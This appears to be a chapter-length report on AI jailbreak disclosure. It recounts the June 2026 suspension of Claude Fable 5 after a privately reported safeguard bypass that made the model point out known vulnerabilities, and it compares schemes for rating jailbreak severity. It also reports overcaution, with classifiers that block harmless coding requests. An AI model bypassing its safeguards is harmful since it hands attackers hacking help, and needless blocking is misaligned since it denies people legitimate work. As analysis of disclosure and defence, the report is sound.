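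The model developers also deserved a report, even if they couldn't fully fix the problem. They could have written clearer guidance for chatbot builders and watched for unusual use of the affected plugins. They are the only people in the chain who can contact the other plugin makers that buy their models, including those outside the 17 in the study.

### Sites that never update

Publishing an attack helps attentive site owners, who can turn off a vulnerable chatbot after reading about it, but it endangers neglected sites, whose chatbots remain exposed to everyone who has read the paper.

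The spot-check of 200 sites suggests that neglect is common among self-run plugins. The chatbot did not work on 30 of the 69 sites that visibly had a self-run plugin, compared with seven of the 93 sites with a hosted one. The most common reason for failure was that the site's OpenAI account had run out of credit. Attackers can't do much with a chatbot that doesn't answer, but an owner who hasn't noticed that it is broken is unlikely to install a security update for it.

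For these owners, a longer embargo would have achieved very little. The plugin makers had about a year to act before Kaya and colleagues published, and only one fixed the flaw. Another six months would mostly have meant more sites with the same problem, and there was already a risk that somebody else would find such a simple mistake.

The researchers published the wording of their test prompts but identified the plugins only by number. For a jailbreak, the reverse usually makes sense, because the public needs the product's name and attackers want the prompt. Here the prompts were ordinary, and a plugin's name would have been more useful to attackers, who could have searched for the plugin's marker to list the vulnerable sites, as the researchers did.

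But because the plugins are numbered rather than named, a site owner who reads the paper cannot tell whether it concerns their own chatbot. The numbering also protects the makers that ignored the report, since customers can't avoid a plugin they can't identify. For text-only chatbots, naming the unrepaired plugins after a final warning would probably have done more good than harm, because an attacker gains little and the makers would have had to answer to their customers. Where a plugin can reach private records, the researchers would do better to contact the exposed sites first and name the plugin a few weeks later. Some owners would ignore the message, and publishing the name would put their sites in more danger. But withholding it to protect those sites would leave every other customer of the plugin uninformed for as long as they stayed online.

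## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest models, according to a source at the company, after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had reported the technique privately, and nobody had published it. The plugin makers, also warned by a private report, had about a year to act.

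### Before the order

Anthropic introduced its Mythos models in April 2026. The models could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks, so Anthropic at first limited access to selected organisations that would use the models to repair their own systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, started with 12 partners and later grew to more than 100, many outside the United States.

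The expansion worried US officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials suspected one new member, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm's access when the government asked. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already pressing for export controls before the public had used Fable 5.

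On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. ExecutiveGov reports that the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The order also gave departments 60 days to develop a classified test for deciding which models were capable enough at hacking to be covered. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that this test was almost certainly not ready when the government acted against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed.

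Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had much stronger ones and went to the public. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the US and UK governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

### From a private report to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days and found that, during routine code repair, it would point out known vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented.

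Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day and added that other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

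On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They set the 90-minute deadline in a call at 1 p.m. According to the Anthropic source, officials cited a "national security threat" on the call but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, wherever they lived, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

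Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), those due to meet Commerce officials on Monday included Nicholas Carlini, who by then worked for Anthropic. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and it returned to the public on 1 July.

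### Why the administration acted

The administration gave several explanations for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller public account on 13 June. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by thezvi, reproduces it with replies. Sacks described Fable 5 as Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the wrong people would get Mythos's hacking abilities. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic had warned the world about Mythos, and Sacks found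 it hard to understand how the company could now call a jailbreak of it minor. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a third explanation. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because this type of letter did not require it.

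These explanations could all be true. Jassy's call may have prompted an evaluation, which persuaded officials that the risk was serious. But without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how much weight officials gave to the jailbreak and how much to their earlier worries about who had access to Mythos.

Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the technique (cited in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

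Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" or something else motivated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

### Amazon's and Anthropic's accounts

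Amazon has said little. Its spokesman told reporters that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that the company keeps those discussions private. Amazon did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Fable 5. Politico's source, whom Nolan quotes, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy was responding to a request rather than bypassing Anthropic. Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

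Anthropic published its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the night of the shutdown. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It called the jailbreak narrow and objected to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

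Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, gave more evidence. Anthropic had tried the same tasks on less capable models, and several found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

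Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but Amazon and the government had the report and could check the results. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

But the comparison addresses only part of the government's concern. It shows that an attacker gained little from the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but not what Fable 5 might have found by the same method in difficult code that nobody had examined, where a stronger model should have the biggest advantage.

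### Moussouris's review and the open letter

The most detailed outside account came from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic was not paying her.

Moussouris found that Amazon's researchers had used only vulnerabilities that were already public or that they had planted themselves. She told the Washington Examiner that they had reported no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had found a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, as defenders need it to do every day. She added that removing this ability would make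 the model worse at defence.

She had also helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software, and she expected the Fable 5 order to harm defenders in the same way.

Her expertise was hard to dispute, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Readers therefore had no second opinion, and the administration didn't offer one. Axios reported that a source familiar with the administration's thinking instead objected that Anthropic had enlisted a "radical Democrat".

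On 14 June, Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). More than 80 security professionals signed it on the first day, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", since defenders already did similar work with other companies' models (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). They also wanted future rules to come from an open process, with "appropriate time given to remediate" before enforcement (Defense One, 2026).

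Moussouris said her colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that many defenders wanted access to these models, but not of how serious the jailbreak was.

### The case for acting first

Most experts who commented publicly opposed the order, but some defended at least part of it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best argument for the order. It argues that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access immediately and settle the technical dispute afterwards, because the government can restore a suspended product within weeks but can't take back an attack that somebody has already built with it.

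This is a reasonable argument when nobody yet knows how far a bypass goes, and Anthropic had spent two months warning people how dangerous Mythos could be. Even thezvi, who called the order "absurdly stupid", later wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

The argument supports a brief pause for Fable 5 much better than it supports the order Lutnick issued, which also restricted Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. The Fable 5 jailbreak gave those partners nothing they didn't already have, so it was a poor reason to take away a tool they used for defence. The government seems to have accepted some of this, since it restored Mythos 5 to some organisations first. Stopping access also disrupted users immediately. A British member of Parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers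 in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered it plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had for years advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. It also notes that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

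### What Anthropic changed

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

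The 99% figure covers one technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris said she had predicted exactly this, and that every US developer was now under pressure to block too much. She was right that more harmless requests would be blocked, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't stop the reported technique.

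Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led it to issue the order.

The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a release. It committed to investigating quickly when it learns of a significant jailbreak, notifying the government and sharing the new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. Separately, it opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

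Anthropic said the commitments partly continued existing work, but it made them just after the government had shown it could take the company's best products off the market. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. The order's scheme is still formally voluntary, but developers of very capable models now have good reason to treat it as compulsory.

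### Who should receive jailbreak reports

The 2 June order also created an AI cybersecurity clearing house. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the clearing house's members as the heads of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, along with the national cyber director. Their job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and help distribute patches. The White House launched the clearing house as Gold Eagle on 14 July.

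It is less clear whether Gold Eagle will handle jailbreaks. Axios expected it to sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Anthropic has promised to take part. But the tasks Steptoe describes concern flaws in ordinary software, for which there are patches to distribute. Amazon's report involved both kinds of problem, because it described a way past a model's safeguards that then revealed vulnerabilities in other people's code.

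On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a process specifically for jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the attack and try variants of it. They would then test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. Depending on the rating, the response could range from blocking one technique to withdrawing a model. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

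This process would have helped in June. The main factual dispute was whether weaker models could do the same thing, and a government laboratory with Amazon's report could have tested that before anyone issued an order. But the testing might take a few days, so officials would still have to decide whether to leave the model online in the meantime.

Authorising disclosure is the most troubling part of the plan. CNAS does not explain whether researchers would need permission to publish or could just ask for advice. If they needed permission, the government could veto publication, a power that critics of coordinated disclosure already fear companies will have. Researchers can publish over a developer's objections once a 90-day deadline passes, but they would find it harder to defy a national security agency. Researchers in other countries would have little reason to accept the agency's authority,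 and Americans could challenge a compulsory rule in court as a restriction on speech.

The agencies would also have their own interests. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence by breaking into computer systems, so it might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. An administration could also delay a paper that embarrassed a favoured company, or publicise one about a company it disliked. The dispute over Fable 5 made both possibilities sound more plausible than they would have a year earlier.

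The government could keep most of the benefits without this power. CAISI could reproduce attacks, compare models and recommend how much detail to publish, but leave the final decision to whoever found the attack. It could also publish its severity ratings and the reasons for them, so outsiders could see whether it treated companies alike.

### Testing, reporting and publishing after Fable 5

A private report contributed to a worldwide shutdown of the model within three days of its release, whereas most arguments about disclosure concern the harm that might follow publication. Amazon told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure recommends, but the practice has no settled rule about when to tell a government or how long the government should wait.

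Developers now have a stronger reason to take even minor reports seriously. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem. This incentive could help researchers whose emails go unanswered. But developers could also protect themselves by restricting outside testing, demanding stricter secrecy agreements or telling officials less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government.

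The suspension also changes the incentives for people who test models. A security team that reports a bypass might lose a tool its own colleagues use, and an Amazon engineer told Fortune that employees were joking that their company had "snitched". A company might also gain by taking a jailbreak of a competitor's model straight to officials. There is no evidence that anyone did this to Anthropic, but it is tempting when officials act on phone calls from executives, an influence that independent researchers don't have.

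Other jailbreak reports may not lead to a suspension. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, and officials told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 even though testers had found universal jailbreaks. The government may now influence releases at an earlier stage. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners.

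The episode may also lead some finders to publish less, as Pliny's decision the following month to withhold a universal technique suggests. But in June, secrecy left the public for days to judge between Sacks's description of a "cyber weapon" and Anthropic's description of minor vulnerabilities, with only one outside reviewer, whom Anthropic had picked. Amazon could have published a short summary of whether the vulnerabilities were new, how serious they were and whether weaker models could also find them. This would have given officials a better basis for deciding whether to shut the model down, without revealing how to get past the safeguards.

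## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged

In June 2026, US officials treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. Decisions about disclosure also depend on how severe a jailbreak is judged to be. A researcher has good reason to wait longer and withhold more if a jailbreak could help someone shut down a hospital than if it only gets a model to solve a textbook exercise. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

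Someone has to decide which jailbreaks matter, because developers can't block them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that June by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### Harmless bypasses

A jailbreak can defeat a safeguard without giving an attacker anything useful. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware and sabotaging power supplies. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of many security professionals' jobs but look just like attacks. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

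Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block the first two groups. To avoid missing dangerous requests, the model also blocks many in the third group and some in the fourth. Anthropic calls this extra caution a safety margin. In its terms, a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests blocked by the safety margin, while narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks unlock dangerous behaviour. The company said every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor.

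The distinction makes sense, but it also favors cautious developers, because a company that blocks more harmless requests can describe more of its safeguards' failures as minor.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

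| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
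| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter weeks to get working, but then produces attacks that few human hackers could write, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a model lists ten possible flaws and only an expert can tell which two are real, the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

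The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores suits such a scale because, if each point multiplies the danger by some factor, adding points is the same as multiplying those factors.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This is because an attack that gives people nothing new does no extra harm, even if thousands use it.

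An assessor can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A particular answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to reduce the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed flaws.

This rule stops a developer from downplaying an embarrassing result after it is scored, but a developer that wants a low rating can still give low scores.

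Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to an SQL injection exercise from common tutorials.

The scale may underrate jailbreaks that mainly help beginners. In defining capability gain, Anthropic asks whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", but Shevlane and Dafoe worried most about people who can use a published technique but could not have discovered it. A jailbreak that turned thousands of petty criminals into competent hackers could do a lot of damage without helping experts. According to Mitchell, the framework also counts a technique that materially reduces the expertise a harmful task requires. Such a jailbreak should therefore score above zero, which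 is important because a zero would end the assessment.

### Log4Shell

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity can change over time. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a great deal of business software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's computers.

In the first part of the example, someone jailbreaks an AI model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw at that time. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something very valuable and gets a high score for capability gain.

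In the second part, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and the assessor stops at CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

This is a sensible way to treat a flaw that everyone already knows about. It also supports Anthropic's side of the argument over Fable 5. Weaker models could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, so by this reasoning the jailbreak would probably get CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the rule just after losing access to its own market for nearly three weeks, so it had an interest in the outcome, although that doesn't make the rule wrong.

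A bigger difficulty is deciding what to compare with existing tools. The answers Amazon's researchers got were of little use to an attacker, but Anthropic's definition refers to the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks. This suggests that assessors should consider what the technique could do as well as what the testers tried. Assessors would then have to test it on difficult, unfamiliar code before giving it a severity score of zero.

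The comparison also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards, because Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools. FAR.AI, Gleave's non-profit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts.

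If an attacker can get the same help from Grok for $300, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little to what they can do. But if several models had weak safeguards, each developer could point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as harmless, and none would have much reason to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to the same reasoning when researchers justify publishing by saying that somebody else would. One solution would be to compare a jailbroken model only with what other models do when their safeguards are working.

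### CNAS's four axes

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June as part of its plan for the US government to assess jailbreaks. The axes cover every kind of misuse, and CNAS does not combine them into a single number.

Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or for many across several fields. Depth is whether it works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, from help people can already get to help with severe harms they could not otherwise cause. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

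Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes, but depth has no direct equivalent. Suppose a jailbreak keeps an agent working for hours to break into a company's network, using only methods that existing hacking tools offer. CNAS would rate it low for unlocks but high for depth, so an official would see at least one warning sign. On the CJS scale, two assessors could place it at opposite ends. One might decide that existing tools were just as good, give it zero for capability gain and stop there. The other could reasonably argue that hours of unattended work would greatly speed up an expert, and give it a high score.

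The schemes also measure breadth differently. A jailbreak that unlocks every kind of hacking, but nothing else, would get Anthropic's top score for breadth and a middling universality rating from CNAS. One that gets mediocre answers about hacking, weapons and sexual content would score at the top of CNAS's universality axis, but the CJS scale would consider only the hacking.

CNAS's scheme is more useful than Anthropic's for deciding how much to publish, because its diffusion axis distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, published the central idea of its attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards but withheld the code and attack text. According to Mitchell, Anthropic's discoverability axis distinguishes techniques that are public, those that standard testing would find, and those that require specialist work and confidential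 reporting. The institute's paper doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories, since it made the idea public without a working attack.

CNAS also recommends protecting likely targets when a jailbreak makes attacks easier for more people. If a jailbreak helped people attack hospital computers, the government could help hospitals strengthen their systems while the developer worked on the model. This is another reason to warn some people before publishing the method.

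### How publication changes the score

On the CJS scale, a public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Posting a jailbreak online can therefore raise its rating without changing how it works. The higher rating is right as a measure of current danger, because more people can use the jailbreak and so the developer has to respond faster.

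A severity score that depends partly on how widely a jailbreak is known is misleading for a researcher who is still deciding whether to publish. The score will be low partly because the jailbreak is secret, and publishing it would end the secrecy. The researcher should therefore score the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it were public. The difference gives a rough idea of how much danger publication would add.

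If the technique is so obvious that attackers probably know it already, the two scores will be close and publishing it will do little extra harm. If it took months to find and produces expert-level attacks, the difference will be large and the researcher should withhold the working prompt. If it offers no capability gain, both scores will be zero and the researcher has no security reason to delay publication.

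Anthropic's treatment of confidential reports has a flaw, though. A jailbreak that anyone could find in an afternoon gets full marks because it is effectively public, but it also meets the description for a score of zero if a trusted reporter found it first and kept it confidential. Full marks would be safer, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same jailbreak. FAR.AI's cost estimates could help here, although they measure how hard it is to find any working jailbreak for a model rather than a particular one.

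The word "trusted" could also make the rating depend on who reports the jailbreak. Anthropic would probably trust a researcher at Amazon to keep quiet, but it might not trust a student it had never heard of. The same private report could then get a higher severity rating if the student sent it.

Tying the score to secrecy also creates bad incentives. A developer can keep ratings down by making finders sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how it responds, and promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, so a researcher whose report has gone unanswered could make it more urgent by posting the jailbreak publicly. Anthropic's public channel for jailbreaks that help with hacking pays nothing, so researchers can't make money from this yet. But a bounty that paid by severity would need to lock the discoverability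 score on the day the report arrived.

Publishing two ratings would remove much of the problem. CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, does something similar. Its base score describes the flaw itself, and optional metrics account for whether attackers have working exploits and where the software is running.

Even with a reliable severity rating, a researcher deciding how long to wait before publishing a jailbreak also needs to know what the developer can do in that time. Assessors can raise a jailbreak's severity level because the developer has no fix in sight. A developer might take the higher level as a reason for longer secrecy, whereas Carlini thinks the lack of a fix is a reason to publish immediately.

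### Developers grading themselves

Developers usually decide how serious a jailbreak of their own model is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies often use unpublished criteria, which differ so much that one company's most serious jailbreak "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. They also think companies have a reason to understate severity, because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing.

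Developers have information that outsiders lack. Measuring capability gain properly may require comparing the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards, which normally only the developer can provide. The developer can also check its records to see whether anyone has already used the technique. These are good reasons to include the developer in the assessment, but not to let it make the final judgment.

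Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other companies to help develop it. They propose that developers publish criteria detailed enough for an expert to check a rating, and let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. A company could overrule the assessor only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics, so the public could see if it regularly understated the severity of its own failures.

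The example of the hacking agent suggests that independent assessors would still disagree about some jailbreaks. Before relying on the scale, its developers could ask several teams to rate the same jailbreaks, then publish how often the ratings matched.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The CJS scale does not cover the jailbreaks that companies treat most secretively. Anthropic pays its biology bounty according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, using an "internal grading rubric" and its "sole criteria and discretion". A researcher whose submission fails can't tell whether the answers were too vague, wrong, or not what the company wanted.

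Publishing a full rubric for weapons questions could be dangerous, since a list of what a correct answer must contain is close to being the answer. But a company can publish its standard without that list. For example, it could explain how much more than a textbook an answer must offer and how many questions a technique must work on, and let vetted specialists check the details privately.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows that some openness about grading is possible. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. It publicly describes in general terms what its tests look for, even in answers about anthrax. An answer must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. Only logged-in researchers can run their answers through the tests, which is sensible because an attacker could also use an automatic grader for weapons instructions to check whether a model's answer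 was complete.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend shared severity standards to these weapons. Anthropic's axes would need some changes. A hacking jailbreak may lose most of its value once everyone can find and patch the flaws it reveals, as in the Log4Shell example, but one that gives instructions for a pathogen may stay dangerous much longer.

### Lessons from software scores

Resilient Cyber thinks the history of CVSS, which software companies have used for nearly two decades, should worry anyone designing a similar scale for jailbreaks. The US government and many companies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS base scores, which do not show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites a research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

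Security specialists developed other systems to address the gaps in CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based approach with an eighth of the repair work. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that considers the circumstances of each flaw.

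The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because it includes ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which both affect how soon an attack is likely. But its rating of a technique doesn't depend on where people use the model. Resilient Cyber says the scale should account for what data the model can reach and what it can do without human approval.

A model developer usually can't know this about every product built on its model, so a single rating couldn't include it. The developer could publish a rating for the technique, and each business could adjust it for its own product. Resilient Cyber expects most businesses wouldn't bother, since few adjusted CVSS ratings. A simple warning might help them more.

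### Competing standards

Resilient Cyber also argues that the companies whose models are being rated should not own the scale. It would prefer an established security organisation to own it, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many AI flaws besides jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST, CISA and the NSA, so developers would have less control over the system than over a scale they wrote themselves.

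So far, the industry has led the work on rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The forum's involvement could make ratings more consistent between companies, but developers would still be judging their own systems, which critics object to. In late November, Anthropic was still calling the CJS scale an early draft.

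The US government has been less open about its own standards. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but decided not to release it. The framework covers capabilities rather than the severity of jailbreaks, but officials need some view of what a model can do before they can judge how dangerous it is for the model to lose its safeguards. Developers and researchers could agree on a public severity scale and still not know whether a jailbreak they rated as low would lead to another order like the one in June.
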